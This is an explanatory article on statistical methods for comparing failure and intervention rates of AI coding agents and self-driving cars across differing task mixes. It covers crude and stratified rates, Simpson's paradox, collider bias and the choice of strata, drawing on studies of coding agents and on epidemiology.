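# Adjusting intervention and failure rates for differing task mixes

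## What a failure or intervention rate averages over

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails divided by the amount of work it does. People use these rates to judge whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, or whether this year's coding agent (software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step programming tasks) is better than last year's. The rate depends on both how reliable the system is and how hard the work is, and a single figure combines the two. Adjusting for task mix means separating them, so that a difference between two rates reflects the systems and not just their workloads.

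Epidemiologists met the same problem with death rates. A district with many old residents tends to have a high death rate even if they are healthy for their age. The New Mexico Department of Health's *Calculating Rates for Health Events* warns that comparing such rates can mislead when the populations differ in age or other relevant ways. Most of the vocabulary for adjusting rates comes from epidemiology and carries over with little change.

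### Events and exposure

The numerator of either rate is a count of events. A failure is any outcome the analyst chooses to count against the system, such as a crash, a wrong answer or a code change that a project's maintainers reject. An intervention happens when a person steps in to correct, stop or take over from the system. Failures and interventions overlap only partly, since a nervous supervisor may step in when nothing is wrong and an inattentive one may miss a failure.

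The denominator of a rate is exposure, the number of tasks, hours or miles in which the event could have happened. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, gives the medical version: new events divided by the total time that everyone in the population contributed. Similarly, a crash rate divides crashes by the total miles that all the cars drove, and an intervention rate divides interventions by exposure.

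Studies of coding agents differ in what they count as an intervention. The *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts comments in which a developer asks the agent to change or fix its work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, separates interruptions, where the user stops the agent mid-task, from corrections that the user sends after the agent has finished a turn. Corrections were more common, so a rate based only on interruptions would miss most of the times users intervened.

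What counts as an intervention can change the direction of a finding. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it more often as tasks grew more complex. But in traffic from Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Involvement here includes approving a step in advance. Approving every step of a long job is impractical, so people stop doing it. An analyst who counted approvals as interventions could conclude that hard tasks need less human attention.

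California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as a deactivation of the autonomous mode, either because a failure in the technology was detected or because safety required the test driver to take control at once. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the replacement rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", and said that the reports had given no meaningful insight into safety. Even the narrower text of the old rule left a good deal to the test driver's judgement of what safety required, so two companies with differently trained drivers could have reported different rates for the same car. The new rules, which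 the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles travelled.

The same product can have a falling intervention rate in one unit of exposure and a rising rate in another. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session with Claude Code in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Across all users, newcomers interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. These figures are compatible because they describe different people, events and units. If only one of them is quoted as "the intervention rate", the reader should know which.

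### Strata and the task mix

A stratum is a group of tasks similar enough in difficulty to compare directly, and a stratum rate is the rate within one stratum. The task mix is the share of a system's exposure that falls in each stratum. The crude rate is the rate over all tasks together, where "crude" means only that the rate is not adjusted for the task mix.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents by how long a human would need for them, which is an estimate of difficulty, not a record of how long the agent ran. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour stratum involved at least one intervention. A task with five interventions counts once in that share. A research group that delegates mostly ten-minute tasks would therefore see quite different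 crude rates from one that delegates mostly day-long tasks, even with the same agent.

For driving, the obvious strata are types of road. According to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety regulator, 1.56 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on rural roads in 2024 and 1.01 on urban roads. The crude national rate was 1.19.

### The crude rate as a weighted average

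The relation between these three numbers is exact. Suppose that stratum *j* holds *n*ⱼ units of exposure and *d*ⱼ failures, and that total exposure is *N*. The crude rate *R* is total failures divided by *N*. Multiplying and dividing each stratum's failures by its own exposure gives

*R* = Σ *d*ⱼ / *N* = Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × (*d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

or, in words, the sum over strata of the share of exposure times the stratum rate. The epidemiologist Miettinen, in *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*, calls this relation fundamental to all understanding of rates and also "a mere algebraic truism". Both are fair. It needs no assumption about why failures happen, only that every unit of exposure falls in exactly one stratum.

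The American road figures provide an easy check. Rural roads carried 31% of the miles, so 0.31 × 1.56 + 0.69 × 1.01 = 1.18 (our calculation). This is 0.01 below the overall rate because it leaves out 343 deaths that the authorities could not place as rural or urban. The shares must be in the same unit as the rates, which here is miles. About 21% of Americans live in rural areas, and using that share instead would give 1.13.

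Miettinen objects that the crude rate's weights come from whatever mix the population or workload happens to have, rather than from a deliberate choice. His example is a group of male agricultural workers who had 5.0 deaths per 1,000 person-years between 1949 and 1953. The oldest age group contributed 16% of the person-years and 54% of the deaths (our calculation from his figures), so a modest change in the number of older men would have changed the crude rate substantially, even if nobody's health had changed.

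An invented example shows the same thing for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a month and fails on 2% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. At first, 20% of its tasks are hard. Later, its users grow bolder and 40% are hard.

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, tasks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| First month, failures | 16 | 40 | 56 | 5.6% |
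| Later month, tasks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | |
| Later month, failures | 12 | 80 | 92 | 9.2% |

The crude rate has risen by nearly two-thirds, although the agent has not changed. With two strata and fixed stratum rates, the change in the crude rate equals the change in the share of hard tasks (20 percentage points) times the gap between the stratum rates (18 points), which comes to 3.6 points. If the agent failed equally often on both kinds of task, a shift in the mix would not change the crude rate.

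The crude rate alone cannot show whether the task mix or the agent changed. If the mix had stayed at 20% hard tasks while the agent's failure rate on them rose from 20% to 38%, the crude rate would still have gone from 5.6% to 9.2%, just as it did when only the mix changed, even though the agent had become almost twice as likely to fail at hard tasks.

Averaging can hide real changes as well as produce false ones. Between 2015 and 2024 the American road death rate hardly moved, from 1.15 to 1.19. NHTSA's figures show that the rural rate fell by 19% and the urban rate rose by 25%, and these changes largely cancelled out. The change in mix had little effect, since the rural share of miles was about 30% in 2015 and 31% in 2024 (our calculation).

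### Comparisons that a changing mix can spoil

An overall rate can mislead when it is used to compare agents that did different mixes of tasks. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers either merge or turn down. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes and 66.1% of the new features. The mix of tasks varied by agent. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, while bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's, the highest share among the five. Pinna and colleagues point out that an agent that mostly writes documentation may therefore look better than a stronger agent that mostly builds features. An agent can even have the better overall rate while doing worse on every kind of task.

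Readers could easily make the same mistake with California's disengagement reports. When the DMV published the latest set in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason is that the old rule required companies to report the road type of each disengagement, but only the total monthly mileage of each vehicle. A reader could therefore count freeway disengagements but not calculate their rate per freeway mile.

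An agent's record can also mislead when it is compared with the agent's own earlier record, as in the invented example, and the mix of delegated work is probably changing. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's agent Codex who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts users rather than tasks, so it shows the direction of the shift but doesn't provide the weights that the identity needs. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt Claude Code more often because they bring it harder work.

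A shift in task mix sometimes has little effect on the overall rate. Maintainers' acceptance of work by Devin, one of the five agents that Pinna and colleagues studied, rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while new features grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of its work. Pinna and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward harder tasks, and suggest that the rise in acceptance may understate Devin's real gains. Any understatement would be small. Even if all of the added feature work had replaced documentation, the acceptance rates for the five agents together imply that the shift would have lowered Devin's rate by only about 1.6 points (our calculation). If it had replaced bug fixes, the shift could have inflated the rise instead, because maintainers accepted just 45.6% of Devin's fixes, compared with 61.6% of its work overall.

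Differences in task mix can also distort comparisons between a system and people. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examines Tesla's safety claims for FSD, its driving-automation software. Tesla's baseline for human driving is one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, so the human rate is about three times as high off highways. Suppose one group of people does 80% of its driving on highways and another does 20%. At Tesla's baseline rates, the first group would have 0.93 major collisions per million miles and the second 1.72 (our calculation). A system as safe as a human on each kind of road would look almost twice as safe as people if it drove the first mix and they drove the second.

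### When the crude rate is the right number

The crude rate is still the right measure when the question is how often the event occurs in the work the system actually does. The Missouri health department's page on *Crude Rates* notes that they account for the total burden of a disease on a community. New Mexico's guide recommends a plain count for the size of a problem, a crude rate for the underlying risk in a given population, and an adjusted rate only for differences that remain after controlling for age.

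A manager who has to staff for interventions is in the same position as the hospital planner. If every failure of the invented agent needs a person to fix it, the later month will bring 92 interventions per 1,000 tasks, and the manager needs enough people to handle them all. The agent would have needed only 56 on the old mix, which may be reassuring when the contract comes up for renewal but doesn't reduce the staff needed that month.

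The crude rate works for this purpose only while the task mix stays the same. If the manager expects more hard tasks next month, a sensible forecast applies the stratum rates to the expected mix rather than last month's crude rate to the expected volume. The strata also matter if some interventions take longer than others. If an intervention takes ten minutes on a routine task and an hour on a hard one, the first month needs about 43 hours of human work and the later month 82, so the staffing requirement nearly doubles while the number of interventions rises by 64%.

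## Simpson's paradox in reliability comparisons

An agent can have a lower crude rate than its rival but do worse on every kind of task, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the standard form as two variables having the same kind of relation in every subgroup of a population but a different kind in the population as a whole. Combining the subgroups can reverse the relation, erase it or create one where there was none. For agents, the two variables are which agent did a task and whether a person had to intervene, and the subgroups are the strata.

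In a full reversal, the crude rates rank the two agents in the opposite order from the rates in every stratum. If agent B were better than agent A on routine tasks and worse on hard ones, the two would have different strengths, and any overall ranking would differ from the ranking in one of the strata.

In the following invented example, each agent has done 1,000 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
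| Routine tasks | 900 | 300 |
| Interventions on routine tasks | 36 (4%) | 6 (2%) |
| Hard tasks | 100 | 700 |
| Interventions on hard tasks | 40 (40%) | 210 (30%) |
| All interventions | 76 | 216 |
| Crude intervention rate | 7.6% | 21.6% |

B needs half as many interventions as A per routine task and a quarter fewer per hard task, but its crude rate is nearly three times as high. Weighted by exposure, A's stratum rates average 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%, and B's average 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.6%. Because A does mostly routine tasks and B mostly hard ones, comparing their crude rates largely means comparing A's routine work with B's hard work.

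### When the ranking reverses

The condition for a reversal is easiest to see if B's advantage is the same in both strata. Suppose that A fails at rate *r* on routine tasks and at the higher rate *r* + *g* on hard ones, and that B's rate is lower by *d* on both. A share *h* of A's tasks are hard. For B the share is *h* + *s*, so *s* is B's extra share of hard tasks. The crude rates are then

A: *r* + *h* × *g*

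B: *r* − *d* + (*h* + *s*) × *g*

and subtracting A's from B's leaves *s* × *g* − *d*. B looks worse than A whenever *s* × *g* is greater than *d*, that is, when its extra share of hard tasks times the gap between hard and routine tasks exceeds its real advantage.

Suppose B's failure rate is 5 points lower than A's on both hard and routine tasks, and hard tasks fail 30 points more often than routine ones. B's overall failure rate will still be higher than A's if B's share of hard tasks exceeds A's by more than about 17 points. If hard tasks fail 60 points more often, a difference of just over 8 points is enough. A smaller difference in task mix can therefore hide a real improvement when difficulty has a larger effect on failure.

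The agents in the table don't quite fit this simple case, because B's rate is 2 points lower on routine tasks and 10 points lower on hard ones. The same subtraction still works if the effects of task mix and performance are calculated separately. B's share of hard tasks is 60 points higher than A's, which, multiplied by the 28-point gap between B's own hard and routine rates, adds 16.8 points to B's crude rate. B's lower rates within each stratum, averaged over A's task mix, subtract 2.8 points. The net difference is 14.0 points, as in the table. B would look worse even with a less lopsided workload, because its crude rate exceeds A's 7.6% once more than 20% of its tasks are hard.

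A reversal cannot occur if the two agents have the same task mix. It also cannot occur if all of one agent's stratum rates are below all of the other's, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest rates it combines. For instance, if B failed on only 3% of hard tasks, its crude rate could not exceed 3% under any mix, and A's could not fall below 4%. If the two agents' rates overlap, a reversal is always possible for some choice of group sizes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

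It also cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, and cautions that the reliability of this figure depends on its sampling assumptions. Those assumptions look doubtful for deployed agents, whose tasks do not arrive at random. A company that gives its hardest tasks to its best agent creates the association between agent and difficulty that a reversal requires.

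### From Yule to kidney stones

Statisticians knew of the problem long before it had a name. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), Yule warned of fallacies from "the mixing of distinct records". He imagined a trait that is not inherited and that occurs in half of all men and a tenth of all women. In a record that pools equal numbers of father-son and mother-daughter pairs, 43% of the children of parents with the trait also have it, compared with 30% of all the children. Yule called this apparent inheritance "illusory". It arises because the parents with the trait are mostly fathers, so their children in this record are mostly sons, who are more likely than daughters to have the trait.

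He also considered trials of a new antitoxin. If women died of the disease more often than men and doctors gave the antitoxin mostly to men, it would seem to work even if it did nothing. His remedy was to treat the same proportion of patients of each sex. For agents, this would mean giving A and B the same proportion of hard tasks. Randomly assigning enough tasks does this approximately, and the analyst doesn't need to know which tasks are hard.

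The paradox is named after Simpson, whose 1951 paper *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* gives a medical example. Among men, 62% of the treated and 57% of the untreated survived; among women, the rates were 44% and 40%. When the sexes are combined, exactly half of each group survived, so the treatment's apparent benefit disappears but does not turn into harm. According to Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Cohen and Nagel were the first to note a full reversal, in 1934, and Blyth first called it a paradox in 1972.

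A well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones shows a full reversal in real data. Open surgery succeeded in 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of those with large ones, while a closed procedure succeeded in 87% and 69%. But over all patients, the closed procedure had the higher success rate, 83% against 78%. Doctors had tended to choose open surgery, the better treatment, for the harder cases, so 263 of the 350 patients who had it had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the closed procedure.

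The condition derived above explains the size of the reversal. The share of large stones was 52 percentage points higher for open surgery than for the other treatment, and success rates were 18 to 20 points lower for large stones than for small ones. By our calculation, this difference in case mix lowered open surgery's overall success rate by about 10 points relative to the other treatment, roughly twice its advantage of 4 to 6 points among stones of similar size.

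### Which table to believe

Separate strata do not always give the right answer, as Simpson had already shown with the example of a pack of cards that a baby had played with. The baby preferred red cards to black ones and court cards (kings, queens and knaves) to plain ones, and made some of them dirty. Court cards made up a smaller share of the red cards than of the black ones, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones, even though the shares were equal in the whole pack.

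The card example has the same counts as Simpson's medical example, with different labels. Simpson thought that the combined table gave the sensible answer about the cards and that the separate tables gave the sensible answer about the treatment. Since the counts are the same, the reason for the difference must lie outside them.

*The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) explains the difference between the two examples by the causes behind each table. In the medical example, sex is a common cause because it affects both a patient's chance of getting the treatment and their chance of surviving. Comparing treated and untreated patients without regard to sex therefore mixes the effect of sex with that of the treatment. In the card example, dirt is a common effect, since a card's colour and face both influenced whether the baby played with it, and so whether it got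 dirty. Sorting the cards by dirt creates an association between colour and face that doesn't exist in the full pack.

The table for agents A and B can be relabelled in the same way. Suppose users look at each task before assigning it and tend to give the hard ones to B. Difficulty then affects both the choice of agent and the chance of an intervention, so the right comparison uses the stratum rates, and B is the better agent.

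If the same numbers instead describe short and long runs, and users choose between A and B by tossing a coin, the crude rates are the right ones to compare and A is the better agent. A finishes 90% of its tasks in a short run, while B takes unnecessary steps and turns 70% of its tasks into long runs. B still has the lower intervention rate among both short and long runs, but replacing A with B would raise interventions from 76 to 216 per 1,000 tasks. Using B causes the longer runs, so comparing only runs of equal length leaves out most of the harm B does.

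The same distinction appears in medicine. *Causal Confirmation Measures*, a paper on measuring the strength of causal evidence, contrasts the case of kidney stones with that of a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure.

Doctors choose a treatment partly based on the size of the stone, so the treatments should be compared using the separate tables for each stone size. The combined table gives the right comparison for the drug, because the drug changes the patient's blood pressure.

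Pearl generalizes this as the back-door criterion. When comparing agents, an analyst should stratify by a variable if the choice of agent does not affect it and holding it fixed removes every association between agent and outcome that does not come from the agent's own effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statistics alone cannot distinguish a common cause from a consequence, because either structure can generate the same data. The analyst therefore has to know how tasks reach the agents.

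Some variables are partly a cause and partly a consequence. A run may be long because the task was hard, because the agent took unnecessary steps, or both. Neither the crude rates nor the rates by run length would then give the right answer, so the analyst needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agent. OpenAI's grouping of tasks by the time a human would need is closer to such a measure than run length is. The next section covers how to choose such groups in practice.

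Pearl proves that an action which makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups. So if the strata are sound and B has a lower intervention rate than A in each of them, replacing A with B would reduce interventions as long as users kept sending the same tasks. If users responded by giving B harder work, interventions could still rise.

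Adjusting for more variables does not necessarily bring the analysis closer to the truth. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income. Each further adjustment can reverse the result, so a change in the estimate is no evidence that the adjustment was right. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, likewise treats the paradox as a question of when to adjust, which statistical criteria cannot settle.

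Not everyone accepts that the paradox is always about causes. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some cases cannot be explained by confounding, the distortion that an unadjusted common cause produces. This dispute matters less for someone choosing between two agents, because they want to know what would happen if the other agent did the work, which is a causal question.

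### Co-authored pull requests

The rule can be hard to apply to real records. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests made by five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025 to find out whether maintainers merge an agent's work more often when a person has helped with it. As a sign of help, the study used the "Co-Authored-By" line that software can add to the description of a commit, a single saved set of changes. It counted a pull request as co-authored if at least one of its commits had this line.

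Maintainers merged 53.8% of the 10,764 co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the 22,832 others, so human help appears to lower the merge rate by 26 percentage points. Comparing the rates separately for each agent changes the result. The last two columns of the table give the merge rate of co-authored requests minus that of the others, in percentage points. The final column compares only requests to the same repository (a project's store of code).

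| Agent | Share of all requests | Share co-authored | Merged, co-authored | Merged, others | Difference | Difference within repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 | +36.2 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 | +1.6 |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 | +7.4 |

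For four of the five agents, co-authored requests did better. They did worse in the pooled figures because Codex, whose work maintainers usually merge, made about 94% of the requests without a co-author, while Copilot and Devin made about 84% of those with one (our calculation). The pooled comparison therefore mostly compares Codex with Copilot and Devin.

Yu and colleagues call this a textbook Simpson's paradox, but they require the relation to reverse only for a majority of agents. The strict definition requires it to reverse for every agent, and Codex is an exception. Codex's difference of −4.4 points is small enough to be chance, as are the positive differences for Cursor and Claude Code, so only Copilot and Devin show clear evidence of a reversal.

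Stratifying by agent makes sense under the causal rule, since the choice of agent affects both how often the co-author line appears and how often maintainers merge the work. But the study did not control for task type or the size of the request, and Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accept documentation much more often than new features. If people help with different kinds of work from those they leave to the agent, the task mix could still explain some of the difference within each agent.

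The co-author line also means different things for different agents. At least 99% of these lines name a person for Copilot, Cursor and Devin, but Claude Code and Codex often list themselves as co-authors. When Yu and colleagues counted only human co-authors, Claude Code's difference rose from 5.1 to 33.8 points, although this estimate is based on only 47 requests.

Comparing requests within the same repository removes differences between projects, some of which use agents more carefully or merge more readily than others. The adjustment is reasonable because a project's habits usually predate any particular request. It reduces Devin's difference from 33.5 points to 1.6 but leaves most of Copilot's. It also leaves less data, since only 12,301 requests came from repositories where the same agent had made both kinds. Devin had only 199 requests without a co-author before this restriction, so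 part of the change in its estimate may come from the change in sample.

Yu and colleagues next adjusted for the number of commits. Copilot's requests without a co-author typically had one commit, and those with a co-author typically had four. More than half of those without a co-author had titles marking them as unfinished drafts, which maintainers would have had little reason to merge. The adjustment reduced Copilot's difference within repositories from 36.2 to 24.4 points. Among requests with more than one commit, the difference fell to 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that no agent shows a clear benefit from co-authorship once repository and commit count are controlled.

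Adjusting for commit count is harder to justify. A person who joins in may fix problems and add commits, so the count may be a consequence of the help, like the long runs in the relabelled example. Adjusting for it would then remove part of the benefit the study set out to measure. The count also affects the measure of co-authorship, because a request with more commits has more chances to contain a co-author line. The study still needs some adjustment for abandoned drafts, but commit count cannot separate them from requests that a person helped to finish.

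The final comparison also includes only 38 Copilot requests with several commits and no co-author, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. The reported result is compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 22-point gain (our calculation from the *p*-value). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a moderate effect. They also point out that developers may choose to work on requests that already look promising, in which case even a large and precise difference wouldn't show that the developers' help caused the merge.

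A different measure of human involvement gave a stronger result. Git, the system that stores the commits, records both who wrote a change and who applied it. Maintainers merged 82.0% of requests in which people did both, 64.3% of those in which a bot wrote the change and a person applied it, and 47.6% of those in which bots did both. These pooled rates again depend on the mix of agents, since at least 11,400 of the 23,200 all-human requests came from Codex, by our calculation. But the gap between the all-human and all-bot groups remained between 25 and 49 percentage points within each agent that had enough data, and within each range of commit counts. Yu and colleagues do not report this comparison within repositories, the adjustment that removed nearly all of Devin's difference.

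## Choosing the groups of tasks to compare within

Stratification compares agents only on tasks of similar difficulty, so its result depends on how the analyst groups the tasks. The analyst first lists the factors that make a task hard and removes any that were not fixed before the agent began. The analyst then groups the tasks by the remaining factors and checks that every agent has tasks in every group before comparing rates within groups.

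For coding tasks, the list might include the kind of change requested, the programming language, the size of the project, how clearly the user described the problem, and whether the project has tests that the agent can run. The user's experience may belong there too, if experienced users bring harder work. All of these exist before the agent's first step. The causal rule for choosing between separate and combined tables excludes any variable that the choice of agent affects, such as the number of steps, retries or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

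It is best to choose the groups before looking at the failures. Rubin (2001) considers this order important for objectivity, because an analyst who has seen the outcomes can keep regrouping the data until the preferred answer appears. Searching for features that predict failure carries a similar risk. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. It tested whether 90 features differed between tasks that no agent solved and similar-looking tasks that every agent solved. Five features passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but four or five would be expected to pass by chance even if all 90 were irrelevant.

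Adjusting for more variables isn't always better. *Observational birth cohorts for causal and predictive inference* advises medical researchers to choose the variables beforehand, from a causal diagram or background knowledge, rather than adjust for everything they have measured.

### Why the length of a run is a poor guide

Run length is an unreliable measure of task difficulty, even though the logs record it for every task, because it depends partly on the agent's design. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats run length as a reflection of task complexity, but also notes that the agent RepairAgent stops after 40 rounds while OpenHands can continue for 100. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that a third agent, SWE-agent, usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands on the same benchmarks. Grouping tasks by step count would make SWE-agent's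 tasks look much harder than OpenHands's, even though they were the same tasks.

That study also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for each of their 19 agents. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

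These results are compatible if hard tasks lengthen every agent's runs and the better agents also tend to work more thoroughly. The better agents read more code before editing and spent a larger share of their steps on checking. A long run can therefore be a sign of a hard task or of a careful agent. The comparison within tasks doesn't show that extra steps would help any particular agent, since the successful and failed runs came from different agents.

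Hard tasks can also produce short runs. In one of the four benchmarks in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models tended to give up early on difficult tasks. An analyst who grouped those runs by length would put the failures with the easy tasks.

### The low birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists encountered the same problem with birth weight, where comparing only small babies makes smoking look protective. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to be small and more likely to die in infancy. But among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. In the United States in 1991, their mortality was 0.79 times that of other small babies. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces the observation to Yerushalmy, who also found that above about 3,000 grams, smokers' babies had the higher mortality.

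*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist VanderWeele's explanation of why comparing only small babies can make a mother's smoking look protective, even if it harms every baby. A baby can be small because its mother smoked, or for another reason such as malnutrition or a birth defect. If the mother did not smoke, the cause must be something else, and some of the other causes are much more dangerous. Many small babies of smokers have no problem other than the smoking, so birth defects are more common among small babies of nonsmokers.

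For agents, a long run is like a low birth weight, taking needless steps is like smoking, and a hard task is like a birth defect. In an invented example, agents A and B each do 800 routine tasks and 200 hard ones, and B is worse at both kinds. Both agents need long runs for the hard tasks, but B also takes long runs on half of its routine tasks.

| | Agent A, failures | Agent B, failures |
|---|---|---|
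| Routine tasks | 32 of 800 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Hard tasks | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Short runs | 32 of 800 (4%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Long runs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 114 of 600 (19%) |
| All tasks | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 138 of 1,000 (13.8%) |

B fails half as often as A in long runs, because two-thirds of B's long runs are routine tasks and all of A's are hard ones. In short runs B does worse than A, just as smokers' babies do worse at higher birth weights. An analyst who treated long runs as hard work would also misjudge B overall. At A's failure rates for long and short runs, B's 600 long and 400 short runs would have produced 256 failures. B had 138, so it would seem to fail about half as often as A on equally hard work, when it fails more often on the same work.

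Low birth weight, like the dirt on Simpson's cards, is an effect of more than one cause, which epidemiologists call a collider. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) write in *Collider stratification bias II* that the biased estimates from stratifying by a collider do not reflect any causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* (2023) adds that such paradoxes can arise in any medical field when researchers ignore the order in which variables occur.

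A rival explanation of the birth-weight figures rests on dividing deaths at each stage of pregnancy by all the fetuses still at risk at that stage, rather than by the babies born then. The equivalent for agents is to divide failures by all the tasks users handed over, rather than by the runs that turned out long.

### Task type

Task type is often the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain, and Pinna and colleagues show how useful it can be. They started with 33,596 pull requests and kept those that were closed, came from projects with permissive licences, and had at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. This left 7,156 pull requests, which a language model had sorted by type. The acceptance rate was 16 percentage points higher for documentation than for new features, a larger gap than the usual difference between agents within a type.

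Pinna and colleagues then compared the agents in pairs within nine types of task. Five agents form ten pairs, so there were 90 possible comparisons. Excluding those where either agent had fewer than ten pull requests left 64. With so many tests, some would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by 64. Only six comparisons passed, five for bug fixes and one for new features. The largest difference was for bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's.

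The other 58 comparisons do not show that the agents were equally good. With 100 pull requests from each agent and acceptance near 66%, a difference would have to reach about 22 percentage points to pass the stricter threshold (our calculation). With 1,000 from each, about 7 points would be enough.

Pinna and colleagues also acknowledge that maintainers may review documentation less strictly. If maintainers are equally lenient with every agent, comparisons within documentation remain fair, but the higher acceptance rate is no longer evidence that documentation is easier. The same uncertainty applies to Devin, whose acceptance rate rose while new features grew as a share of its work. Features may be harder to build, or maintainers may examine them more closely. An analyst should adjust for the shift in either case, but the shift means Devin took on harder work only if features are harder to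 build.

Review may also be stricter for some agents than for others. Copilot's pull requests received 4.94 reviews each on average and Codex's received 1.39. Stratifying by the number of reviews would not solve this, because poor code may itself need more rounds of review. Comparing requests within the same project, as Yu and colleagues did, would be better, but Pinna and colleagues did not adjust for the project.

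The type labels have a similar weakness, because they describe the finished pull requests rather than what the users asked for. An agent that responds to a bug report by building a new feature could move its work into a different stratum. Labels based on the original request would avoid this. Even accurate labels are coarse, because a bug fix can take a few minutes or several days.

### The time a skilled person needs

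Human working time gives a finer scale that applies to many kinds of task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a common currency. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses it for its time horizons, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task while being timed, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. The logarithm of this time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates.

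How long a task takes depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success fitted the contractors' times better, perhaps because an agent also starts without knowing the project. An analyst who mixes estimates from maintainers and newcomers could put identical tasks in different strata. The analyst may also need to group tasks by messiness, since Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. The features they count as messy include novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work.

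Equal increases in the time a task takes humans don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Average difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Splitting that range at ten minutes would therefore do little to separate easy tasks from hard ones, whereas a single stratum from 30 minutes to five hours would combine tasks of very different difficulty. Individual tasks within the 2-to-30-minute range still differ in difficulty, so the analyst would need to separate them by some other feature.

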